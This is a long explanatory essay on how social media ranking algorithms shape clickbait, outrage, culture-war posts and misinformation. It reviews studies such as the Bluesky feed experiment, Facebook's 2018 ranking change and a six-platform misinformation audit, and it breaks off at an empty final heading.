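To identify clickbait, Facebook began in August 2014 to measure how long people stayed away after clicking a link. If they came straight back, the article had probably let them down. Facebook also compared clicks with likes, comments and shares, on the theory that an article many people open but few discuss wasn't worth opening. Digiday objected that measuring time away could hurt publishers who deliver the news efficiently, because a reader who learns the football score in six seconds and returns to Facebook looks the same as one who has been tricked.

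Over the next two years, Facebook added measures of how long people spent reading posts, including those they neither liked nor commented on (Fortune, 2016). But Peysakhovich and Hendrix acknowledged in August 2016 that pages were still relying on clickbait.

So Facebook's staff classified tens of thousands of headlines using the two questions, then built a system to find phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as an email filter finds spam. The feed placed links lower if they came from pages or websites that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if those pages or websites stopped. A filter like this should do well on phrases like "You'll never believe", but exaggeration is harder to catch because an exaggerated headline can use ordinary wording, and someone has to read the article to find out that its promise is false.

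By December 2017 Facebook was also penalizing engagement bait, which had spread because likes, shares and comments all raised a post's position in the feed. Silverman and Huang describe a model trained on hundreds of thousands of classified posts. Facebook extended the penalty to comments in November 2018 and to spoken requests in videos in January 2019, which suggests that people had started making their requests in those places instead. Eight years on, X is labelling posts that solicit replies.

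The companies published no figures that would let outsiders judge how much any of these changes reduced clickbait. Each change made one tactic less profitable, but writers who wanted a large audience could either write something better or look for another tactic that the new measure missed.

### A model of competing creators

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators choose what to post. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but quality benefits users and tricks harm them. A creator earns something each time the platform shows the post, but puts in the effort of making it only once.

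The platform recommends the most engaging post that the user would still accept. In the simplest version all users are alike, tricks cost nothing, and:

**engagement = quality + tricks**

**value to the user = 1 + quality − tricks**

A post that took no effort, such as a friend's quick snapshot, has a value of 1. The user skips any post whose value would be below zero.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
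|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality and tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The second post is the best for the user, but it loses to the third, which took no effort to make. A creator can't beat the third post with more tricks alone, because the user would skip the new post. They also have to add quality, and more quality lets them use more tricks without losing the user. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and creators end up offering posts that are only just worth the user's time.

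If the platform instead picked at random among the acceptable posts, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances, so creators would put effort into neither. Users would get posts worth 1 each, compared with 0 under engagement-based ranking.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are equally tolerant of tricks and an effortless post has some value to them. If an effortless post has no value, users gain nothing under either rule. The result is therefore more worrying for a feed of friends' snapshots than for a feed of documentaries, because a documentary made without effort probably isn't worth watching.

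In a version of the model where two kinds of user differ in their tolerance, engagement-based ranking can do better than random choice if the two tolerances are close, and worse if they are far apart.

In the model, the average quality of what people consume falls when tricks take more effort, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would no longer waste effort on working it out. By that reasoning, X's publication of its weights might be good for quality.

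But higher quality doesn't necessarily leave users better off. When tricks take no effort and users are alike, users in the model consume as much quality as they would if the platform ranked directly on quality, but they get no net value because the tricks cancel out the benefit. For example, an infuriating thumbnail and repeated false endings can spoil a well-researched video.

Even a platform that cares only about engagement can get less of it by ranking posts on engagement than by ranking them on quality. This can happen when users vary widely in their tolerance for clickbait, because each creator then aims at a narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality. It doesn't happen when users are identical. A real platform can't observe quality directly, though Immorlica and colleagues suggest that it could ask a sample of users.

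They looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in survey data on tweets from 1,730 people, collected by Milli and colleagues. They used a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is thin support for the prediction because likes are a form of engagement, and the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

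A bigger difficulty is that users in the model know what a post is worth to them before they consume it. This assumption fits ragebait reasonably well, but clickbait depends on people not knowing. The paper's clickbait example avoids this problem by having users quit the platform, rather than skip the post, once they have had enough, but people may put up with a lot of bad headlines before quitting.

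### Teaching people what travels

If creators respond to ranking as the model assumes, a feed affects even people who never use it. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and neglected how years of ranking change the posts available to everyone. Ranking spreads some messages more widely than others, and the people who post learn which ones.

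This could happen because the same people change how they write, or because people whose posts do well keep posting while others give up. Either would change what gets posted, and the second could happen without anyone learning to write differently.

The argument also explains why an experiment could fail to detect the harm. In the earlier example, 12 of every 100 posts in the ranked feed are political insults, against 8 in the chronological feed. Suppose that without ranking, people would have written only 4 insults per 100 posts. An experiment that moves some users to the chronological feed compares 12 with 8. It can't detect the rise from 4 to 8, because both groups read posts by people who have already adapted to ranking. Clementson argues that small or mixed effects on individual readers can coexist with serious damage to the whole supply of posts.

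They can also occur without any damage. Explaining why experiments would miss an effect is not evidence that the effect exists, so evidence of damage has to come from how people who post behave.

There is decent evidence that people who post respond to rewards. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, report that users quickly learn that interesting, attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. Upworthy systematically learned what attracted attention, and Robertson and colleagues note that other publishers adopted its methods. Some political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had altered what they posted. Facebook also counted on publishers to respond when it penalized pages that repeatedly used engagement bait, and it phased in the penalties over several weeks to give them time to adapt.

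It is less clear how much of this comes from ranking. People would also chase likes on a chronological feed, and newspapers ran lurid headlines long before feeds existed. Ranking increases the reward for a successful post by showing it to many more people, but none of these sources measures how much ranking has changed what people write.

An experiment to measure how ranking affects what people post would have to randomise the people who post instead of the people who read. A platform could stop using predicted replies to rank posts by a random half of its creators, in every user's feed, and check six months later whether those creators were starting fewer arguments. The two halves would still read and copy each other, which would make the difference between them harder to detect. Randomising whole countries or language communities would reduce that problem.

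Facebook accidentally ran something close to an experiment on whether posters learn from ranking when it introduced its penalty for engagement bait in different languages at different times. The penalty started with English posts in December 2017, then reached Portuguese on 4 April 2018, Thai and Turkish on 26 April, and Polish and Greek on 25 June. If posters learn from ranking, requests for likes should have become rarer in that order. Researchers would need to count everything people wrote, including posts the feed rarely showed, because the penalty alone could reduce what readers saw. X's claim that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude also concerns what people see, so it doesn't show whether people write less of it.

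### When posts cost almost nothing

Upworthy's editors had to think up their 25 headlines themselves, but a language model can write that many in seconds, and other AI tools can produce the pictures and video. This makes it practical to publish AI filler, meaning posts mass-produced with AI to collect views, with little concern for whether anyone is glad to have seen them.

Payment by views makes filler profitable. If a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views, a video that costs $200 to make needs 200,000 views to break even, so its maker has good reason to care whether people like it. A video that costs 20 cents needs only 200 views, so someone can publish 1,000 of them for the same $200 and let the ranker find the few that become popular. X lowers the score of an author's second and third posts, but that won't help much if the person runs a hundred accounts.

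In the creator-competition model, quality rises when clickbait tricks take less effort, because creators put the effort they save into competing on quality. But each creator in the model makes exactly one post, so it doesn't cover someone making filler, who could use the saved effort to make more of it.

AI-made posts can be worthwhile. A history teacher might use AI to animate a lesson they could never have afforded to film, and payment by views would reward that too. A count of AI-made uploads is a poor measure of harm because it includes useful videos like this one and videos that nobody watches, which waste storage but do little other harm. The share of people's viewing that goes to AI-made posts would be more informative, especially if researchers also asked viewers whether they wanted to see them.

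## Culture-war commentary and outrage

Contempt for a group of people is as cheap to post as AI filler, and it also earns engagement. Culture-war commentary means posts that treat a social or moral dispute as a fight between identity groups, such as city people and country people, or believers and atheists. People often confuse it with other kinds of heated post. Suppose a town is arguing about a new cycle lane:

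- "The lane will remove 40 parking spaces, and the shops can't afford that" is political disagreement.
- "Whoever drew this map is an idiot" is incivility. It's rude, but it's about one person's work.
- "A lorry killed a child at this junction after three warnings. The council should be ashamed" is moral protest.
- "Smug cyclists have always despised working people" is culture-war commentary.

Culture-war commentary can be polite. In a discussion of a new cycle lane, the comment "It's sad that people like that have never cared about families like ours" contains no insult, but it turns a disagreement about the lane into a fight between two kinds of people.

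### Protest and contempt

The last two posts on the list are both angry, so a better way to tell them apart is to ask whether the complaint would end if somebody acted differently. The protesters would have what they asked for if the council rebuilt the junction, but no change to the lane would satisfy the person who thinks cyclists despise workers.

The test is harder to apply when the injustice is unequal treatment of identity groups. The post "Police here stop black drivers three times as often as white ones" names two groups because the complaint is that the police treat them differently. It still counts as protest, since the police could change whom they stop. If the writer adds "and white people here like it that way", the post becomes partly culture-war commentary, and reasonable people will disagree about which part matters more.

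Software can't easily apply this test. Researchers and platforms often use a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Google's widely used classifier, Perspective, defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition concerns manners, so the classifier may rate the post about the dead child as toxic, especially if the writer swears, and miss the polite sneer.

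The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the social network Bluesky, gives examples of real posts and how they were classified. Perspective classified a delighted post about improvements to Blender, a 3D graphics program, as toxic because it was full of swearing. About 10% of the posts it classified as constructive also counted as moral outrage. One of these called for an investigation into Florida officials' use of emergency resources to relocate migrants, and called the treatment of those people morally disturbing. The classifier correctly labeled this post as outrage, so a feed that demoted all outrage would demote it even though it was also classified as constructive.

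### Why hostile posts draw engagement

Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, trace the spread of moralised posts to motivation, attention and design. People want to show which group they belong to, moral and emotional language draws their attention, and platforms reward posts that get a reaction.

In the cycle-lane example, a driver who shares the post about smug cyclists shows his friends whose side he is on. A cyclist who sees it replies with an objection. Both actions can raise the post's score. The post about parking spaces gives neither of them much reason to respond.

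### What the word counts found

For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, ranging from 17% for same-sex marriage to 24% for climate change. If the effect compounds, as their model assumes, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than the same tweet with none.

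In tweets about same-sex marriage, posted when many people were celebrating, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Tweets about gun control and climate change that used moral-emotional language spread more among people on the writer's own political side than among opponents.

Naming the opposing political side seems to predict sharing more strongly than emotional language does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing side was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share or retweet. The table gives the range across both platforms and both political sides.

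| Each additional word | News outlets | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the opposing side | +29% to +57% | +58% to +180% |
| Is moral-emotional | +10% to +17% | about +5% to +10% |

Words about opponents also predicted more "angry" reactions on Facebook. In posts from liberal news outlets, each such word was associated with more than three times as many angry reactions.

However, the count of words about the other side included politicians' names. One of the most shared posts in the data announced President Trump's impeachment, and it counted because a liberal outlet had named a Republican. People would have shared such major news without any animosity. The figures therefore measure how well posts about opponents do, whether or not they are hostile.

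The pattern also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers partisan accounts in July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden ended his campaign eight days later. Hostility to the other side usually predicted engagement best, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive right after each event.

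Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They made up an absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", which predicts that tweets spread further if they contain more of the letters X, Y and Z. They report that these letters predicted more sharing in four of their six collections of tweets (quoted on a blog by Bownds, 2022). The theory about moral-emotional words performed no better overall. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature will correlate with sharing, because how far a tweet spreads varies with its length, topic and author.

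The original team replied with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2025). FORRT, a project that tracks replications, reports its estimate as 13% more sharing per word, with a plausible range of 6% to 20%. The correlation is therefore probably real but smaller than the first study suggested. But pooling can't fully resolve Burton and colleagues' objection, because a confounder that affects every study also affects their average.

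None of these word counts isolates the effect of the ranking algorithm either. A tweet can get more retweets because people like it more or because the algorithm showed it to more people.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. People had been commenting and sharing less during 2017. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported details of the change from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

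Facebook scored these interactions, giving 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or a reshare with a message. It then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. Before that adjustment, a substantial comment earned 30 points whether it congratulated a new parent or insulted another commenter.

Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that a change to its feed algorithm had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Some of the parties that had become more negative worried about the effect on democracy.

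A Facebook research team had already warned the company in 2018 that its "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", according to a separate Wall Street Journal report cited by Rathje and colleagues. Executives reportedly shut the research down and declined to make the changes the team proposed.

Facebook later changed the system. In 2020 it removed the boost that civic and health posts got when they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to notes from a meeting that April, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. The Washington Post reported that in September 2020 Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, once worth five likes, to zero, and that people were as active as before. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less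 weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Meta replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the parties had complained only that the change rewarded them for going negative. Their complaint carries some weight because they were admitting to behaviour that made them look bad. It isn't proof, because parties like to blame others for their attacks, and nobody compared them with similar parties that the change didn't affect.

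### Three feeds on Bluesky

An experiment can avoid many of these problems if researchers control the ranker. Brady, Doyle and colleagues could do so on Bluesky because it lets outsiders build feeds. They recruited 2,000 active users in the United States, all Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

- The engagement-based feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky and picked those most similar to what the user had liked before.
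- The chronological feed, by the supplement's description, drew on posts from all of Bluesky, so it wasn't limited to accounts the user followed.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the same popular posts as the engagement-based feed, then lowered toxic political posts and political posts by very active accounts, and raised constructive political ones.

Participants agreed to log in twice a day, engage at least three times a week and complete a weekly survey. Of the 2,000 who enrolled, 1,475 met the minimum for participation. The researchers also collected about 20 million Bluesky posts. Nearly a quarter were political and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

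The engagement-based feed amplified outrage and political posts, more strongly after the election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports the increases shown in the first row of the table. The other rows, from the supplement, describe what users believed about Bluesky.

| Engagement-based feed compared with the chronological feed | Before the election | After the election |
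|---|---|---|
| Outrage and political posts in the feed | about 37% more | nearly 80% more |
| Users' estimate of the share of posts that are political | 3.2 points lower | no clear difference |
| Users' estimate of the share of posts that are toxic | 3.8 points lower | no clear difference |
| How acceptable users think others find toxic posts (−50 to 50) | 5.2 points lower | 4.8 points lower |

Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% rise after the election for political posts alone, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably describes outrage. Both are relative increases.

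The chronological feed closely matched what people were posting across Bluesky, so these figures compare the ranked feed with the platform as a whole. Unlike Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, they don't show how much more outrage the ranker selected from the accounts a person followed.

Compared with users of the chronological feed, users of the engagement-based feed thought other people found toxic posts less acceptable. The researchers had expected them to think such posts were more common and more acceptable. Users of the engagement-based feed also underestimated how acceptable their fellow participants found these posts. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady describing this error the wrong way round. Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw many objections, and that readers take the argument as a sign of disapproval.

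Users of the engagement-based feed did come to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election.

Participants' own posting, liking and sharing didn't detectably change. This is weak evidence of no effect, because few of them engaged with hostile posts at all. Brady explains in the published peer-review file that, for most kinds of post, the data could rule out only very large changes, roughly a fall of 50–70% or a rise of 100–175%. The experiment could therefore have missed a 50% rise in how often people shared moralised posts, which would matter a great deal across a whole platform.

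Bluesky's users also lean left, and activity on the platform grew more than tenfold around the time of the study. That growth can't explain the differences between randomly assigned groups, but the size of those differences might not be the same on a larger, more politically mixed platform.

### The "diversified extremity" feed

Small adjustments to posts' scores were enough to change their order in the redesigned feed. In a May 2024 pilot, the researchers scored each post by multiplying the logarithm of its likes by a number between 0.965 (for a purely toxic post) and 1.02 (for a purely constructive one). If two real posts that the classifier rated each had 1,000 likes, the one that was an insult would rank as if it had about 830, and the one that was a reasoned argument for reducing inequality would rank as if it had about 1,140. The full experiment added a penalty for accounts that posted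 more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1%.

The redesigned feed showed people fewer toxic, moralised, negative and political posts than the engagement-based feed, both before and after the election. Kellogg Insight attributes this to turning down the loudest accounts without telling the algorithm to moderate content. But the formula directly ranked toxic political posts lower, so the drop in toxicity was partly by design. The drop in moralised posts is more informative, because people can moralise without being toxic.

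The feed was supposed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed did. Brady gives two reasons. The engagement-based feed amplified outrage, which some constructive posts also express, and the penalty for frequent posting affected people who write long, reasoned political threads. In the supplement, very active accounts posted more constructive content on average than others, but also more toxic content.

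The researchers first called this feed "representative", but changed the name after a reviewer objected that it wasn't representative in other ways, such as the topics it covered. A feed that matched Bluesky's posts exactly would still have shown frequent posters more often than other users.

After the election, users of the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. They also logged in about as often, but participants had agreed to log in twice a day, so this is little evidence of whether a company would lose users by adopting the redesigned feed. About 17% of the people who tried the redesigned feed dropped out, compared with 20% for the engagement-based feed and 22% for the chronological one, but those differences could be due to chance.

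### How a few accounts make everyone look hostile

A small number of very active people can give readers a false picture of everyone else. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users. Ten of them each post 20 insults a day, and the other 990 each write one ordinary post. Insults then make up 200 of 1,190 posts, or about 17%, although only 1% of users write them. If the ranking algorithm shows each insult 1.5 times as often as an ordinary post, insults fill about 23% of the feed. A reader who judges people by the feed will think that nearly a quarter of them are hostile, rather than 1%.

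Most of that error comes from how often the ten people post, so it would appear in a chronological feed too. Ranking adds to it, partly by concentrating attention on fewer accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit. Among 376 participants, evenly split between left and right, the chronological feeds contained posts from about 22,900 accounts and the ranked feeds from about 11,800. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179.

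Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility in the ranked feed, as did those that Musk replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, Musk's attention and verification. The comparison was observational, so it can't prove that agitation caused the gain.

On Bluesky, popular posts from strangers were more toxic than posts from accounts people followed. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside users' networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from within them.

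Readers also misjudge individual posts. In a study described in the Daily Northwestern's *Kellogg Prof. William Brady talks new study about moral outrage on Twitter* (2023), researchers contacted people within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged or happy they felt. When 650 other people guessed the writers' feelings from the tweets, they thought the writers were more outraged than the writers had reported. Some writers may have played down their anger to the researchers, but a tweet also lacks the shrug or half-smile that would soften the same words in person.

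The Bluesky surveys suggest that ranking is only part of the problem. Even users of the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on the platform by about 33 percentage points; the true share was around 6%, according to the classifier. Some of that gap may be because people consider more kinds of posts toxic than the classifier flags, and some because vicious posts are easier to remember than dull ones. Before the election, users of the engagement-based feed made slightly more accurate estimates, even though more of the posts they saw were toxic.

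## Misinformation in ranked feeds

People may overestimate how much of their feeds is false, as well as how much is hostile. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Researchers who measure it usually find far less, though the amount depends on what they count.

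### A true story about a death

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation shared with intent to deceive. If a vitamin seller invents a story that vaccines contain microchips and a worried aunt passes it on to her family, only the seller is spreading disinformation, even if their posts are identical. Engagement-based ranking makes no distinction between the two because it predicts readers' reactions, not writers' motives. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), an audit of six platforms by professional fact-checkers, counts both kinds together because nobody can reliably tell from a single post what its author intended.

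Many studies measure misinformation by counting links to websites on a list of unreliable sources instead of judging individual posts. This works even for stories that no fact-checker has seen yet, but it overcounts misinformation when unreliable sites publish accurate stories and undercounts it when reputable outlets publish false or misleading ones.

In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran an article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the US Centers for Disease Control was investigating why. The story was factual and made clear that the authorities had not established a link to the vaccine. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and many probably saw only the headline.

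The headline leaves out how often people die anyway. If 1% of a population dies each year, about 380 of every million people will die in any two-week period, with or without a recent vaccine. The number is much lower among healthy doctors, but once millions of people have been vaccinated, a few deaths like this one are almost certain to happen by coincidence. A reader who doesn't think of that may conclude that the vaccine killed the doctor.

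The American Psychological Association (2024) used the article as a prime example in its consensus statement on health misinformation because the framing raised concern. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist and one of Budak's co-authors, told the Pulitzer Center that he didn't think it was useful to call the story misinformation.

The headline probably counts as misinformation under the definition used here, since it misled people. But Nyhan has a point, because that label suggests the article should be removed, and a platform that removed it would be suppressing accurate news about a death that officials were still investigating. Adding the missing context, as X's Community Notes try to do, would be better.

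### Whether falsehood travels faster

Arguments about misinformation often conflate three questions: whether falsehood spreads faster than truth, whether ranking adds to that spread, and whether seeing falsehoods changes what people believe or do. The answers can differ. For example, a rumour can spread quickly through a chronological feed by retweets alone, and a ranking algorithm can show a falsehood to many people without changing anyone's mind.

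The best-known study of how fast misinformation spreads, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), found that false news travelled faster, farther and more broadly than true news on Twitter. The usual explanation, recounted in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), is that false stories are more novel and stir stronger emotions. Ranking can't be the main reason, because the tweets dated from 2006 to 2017 and Twitter's feed was chronological for most of those years.

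The study compared stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Fact-checkers mostly pick disputed claims and seldom check routine news, so the result applies to contested stories and may not hold for news in general. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and most differences in how they had spread disappeared. False stories seem to go further because each person who sees one is a little more likely to pass it on.

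Most people may still get their news from mainstream outlets. Li and Gao examined about 40 million tweets on the 2024 US election and found that tweets linking to low-credibility sites averaged about a third as many views as those linking to mainstream outlets, probably in part because those outlets have more followers.

Outrage is one reason people pass falsehoods on. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and reported two experiments with 1,475 people. Unreliable sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and outrage helped their stories spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it made them angry. A prompt that asks people to think about accuracy may have little effect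 on someone who is sharing an article to show which side they are on.

A ranker may also promote a false article because people are sharing it to denounce it, according to a passage from the study quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice (2024).

### What ranking adds

In the most comprehensive test that Budak and colleagues know of, Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the ranked feed.

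A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, reliable or not, while a company that ranks posts can push unreliable sites down. Facebook did this in November 2020, when it changed its ranking to favour higher-quality news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers after the change, based on browsing records from 1.3 million American desktop users. The change had little effect on those publishers' month-to-month traffic.

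The 2020 result therefore shows what ranking can do when a company wants it to. Science Feedback notes that in early 2025 several platforms cut their fact-checking programmes or the teams responsible for them, so the same test might produce a different result now.

On X, the evidence points the other way but is less direct. Li and Gao cite a 2024 audit by Giulio Corsi that found that X amplified low-credibility content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,120 X accounts that AI agents ran for 24 days from election day in 2024. Each agent had one of 14 invented personalities, drawn from census and survey data, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Across more than 200,000 posts, the ranked feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning content relative to the chronological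 feed. Those categories probably overlap with misinformation, since unreliable sources provoke more outrage, but how angry a post is doesn't reliably show whether it is true.

Li and Gao suggest how X's formula might favour unreliable sources. The formula adds up predicted actions, so a tweet that people will like and retweet but not discuss can still score well. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33% of replies, retweets and quotes for low-credibility tweets and 46% for high-credibility ones. In a simulation of the 2023 ranker, the researchers lowered the scores of tweets that seemed unlikely to draw replies or quotes. This cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by up to about 8% of its previous level.

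That is a modest change, measured against another ranking formula rather than a chronological feed. Low-credibility tweets already scored lower on average under X's formula. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, about three quarters shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets. X has cut the weight of replies since 2023, but this made no detectable difference in the simulation.

Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, which is a more serious problem because ragebait also gets replies. A formula that requires replies could reduce links to dubious websites while promoting posts meant to start arguments.

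### The 2025 audit of six platforms

For their audit, Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, selecting posts with probability in proportion to their views, and fact-checkers judged each one. They also compared how much engagement reliable and unreliable accounts received relative to their follower counts.

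| Platform | Misinformation among posts on the chosen topics | Interactions per post per 1,000 followers: unreliable accounts | Reliable accounts | Other accounts | Share of the misinformation containing AI-made images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 27 | 12.7 | 38.2 | 24% |
| Facebook | 15% | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 7% |
| YouTube | 12% | 8 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 19% |
| X | 11% | 11.9 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 4% |
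| Instagram | 8% | 13.3 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 3% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0% |

The percentages in the first column apply to posts found by searching for war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics, not to everything on a platform. Half of the search terms were ones that often or mainly appear in misleading claims, and the researchers removed entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts from the results. The figures are therefore better for comparing platforms, or tracking one over time, than for estimating how much misinformation an ordinary feed contains. TikTok's figure, about a quarter, had risen from about 20% in the spring of 2025.

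Science Feedback calls the gap in engagement per follower between unreliable and reliable accounts a "misinformation premium". On X, unreliable accounts got roughly ten times as much engagement per follower as reliable ones, up from about four times in the previous audit. But accounts in neither group, many of which mainly posted opinions, got even more than unreliable ones on X, TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. On those platforms, the premium may exist more because news outlets' followers seldom react to routine headlines than because falsehood has an advantage. This explanation fits Facebook and YouTube less well, since unreliable accounts there also outperformed accounts in neither group by a wide margin.

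Nor does the premium show what ranking contributed, since the audit had no chronological feed to compare.

The same limitation applies to AI-made material. The fact-checkers identified it by eye and didn't try to detect AI-written text, so the true shares are probably higher than the table shows. Health was the most common subject, and some videos featured invented doctors. Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives labelling figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are presumably shares of all the AI-made misinformation in the sample, since they add up to roughly 16.5%. They can't be rates for each platform, because an overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it.

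### Exposure times persuasion

A falsehood that changes minds does little damage if hardly anyone sees it, and a mildly misleading story can do a lot if everyone does. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand put this into a simple formula for posts about COVID vaccines on Facebook:

**impact = number of views × effect of each view**

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) first used survey experiments with a total of 18,725 participants to measure how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The paper then used these results to build a model that predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, and weighted each prediction by the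 link's views.

CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota, reports the main figures. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Spread over Facebook's 233 million American users, that is about 0.037 views each, or one view for every 27 people. False claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives

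0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 percentage points per user,

which is close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05.

Unflagged stories that still cast doubt on the vaccine lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged stories. Each view had less effect than a view of a flagged story, but there were hundreds of millions of views. If each one lowered intention by 0.75 points, half the effect of a false claim, an average of three views per user would lower it by about 2.28 points. That is plausible, since vaccine links were viewed 2.7 billion times, or nearly 12 times per user.

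The Tribune article had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Its total effect would have been larger than theirs even if each view had only a fifth as much effect as a view of a flagged link.

A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people amounts to about 5.3 million who no longer intended to get vaccinated. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports Allen's rough estimate that 3 million actually went without the vaccine. Both numbers depend on adding up small effects across many views. A third worrying headline might have less effect than the first, or a reassuring one the next day might undo it. The intentions people report in a survey just after reading a headline can also fade before their appointment.

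The comparison also can't show that outright falsehoods are harmless. Flagged links had few views partly because Facebook reduced their distribution, according to a passage from the paper quoted in VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. Without that reduction, the 46-fold difference would presumably have been smaller. The study does undermine the idea that a platform can deal with the problem by finding and demoting false claims, because a fact-checker would pass most of the stories with the largest estimated effect.

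### How rare it is, and for whom

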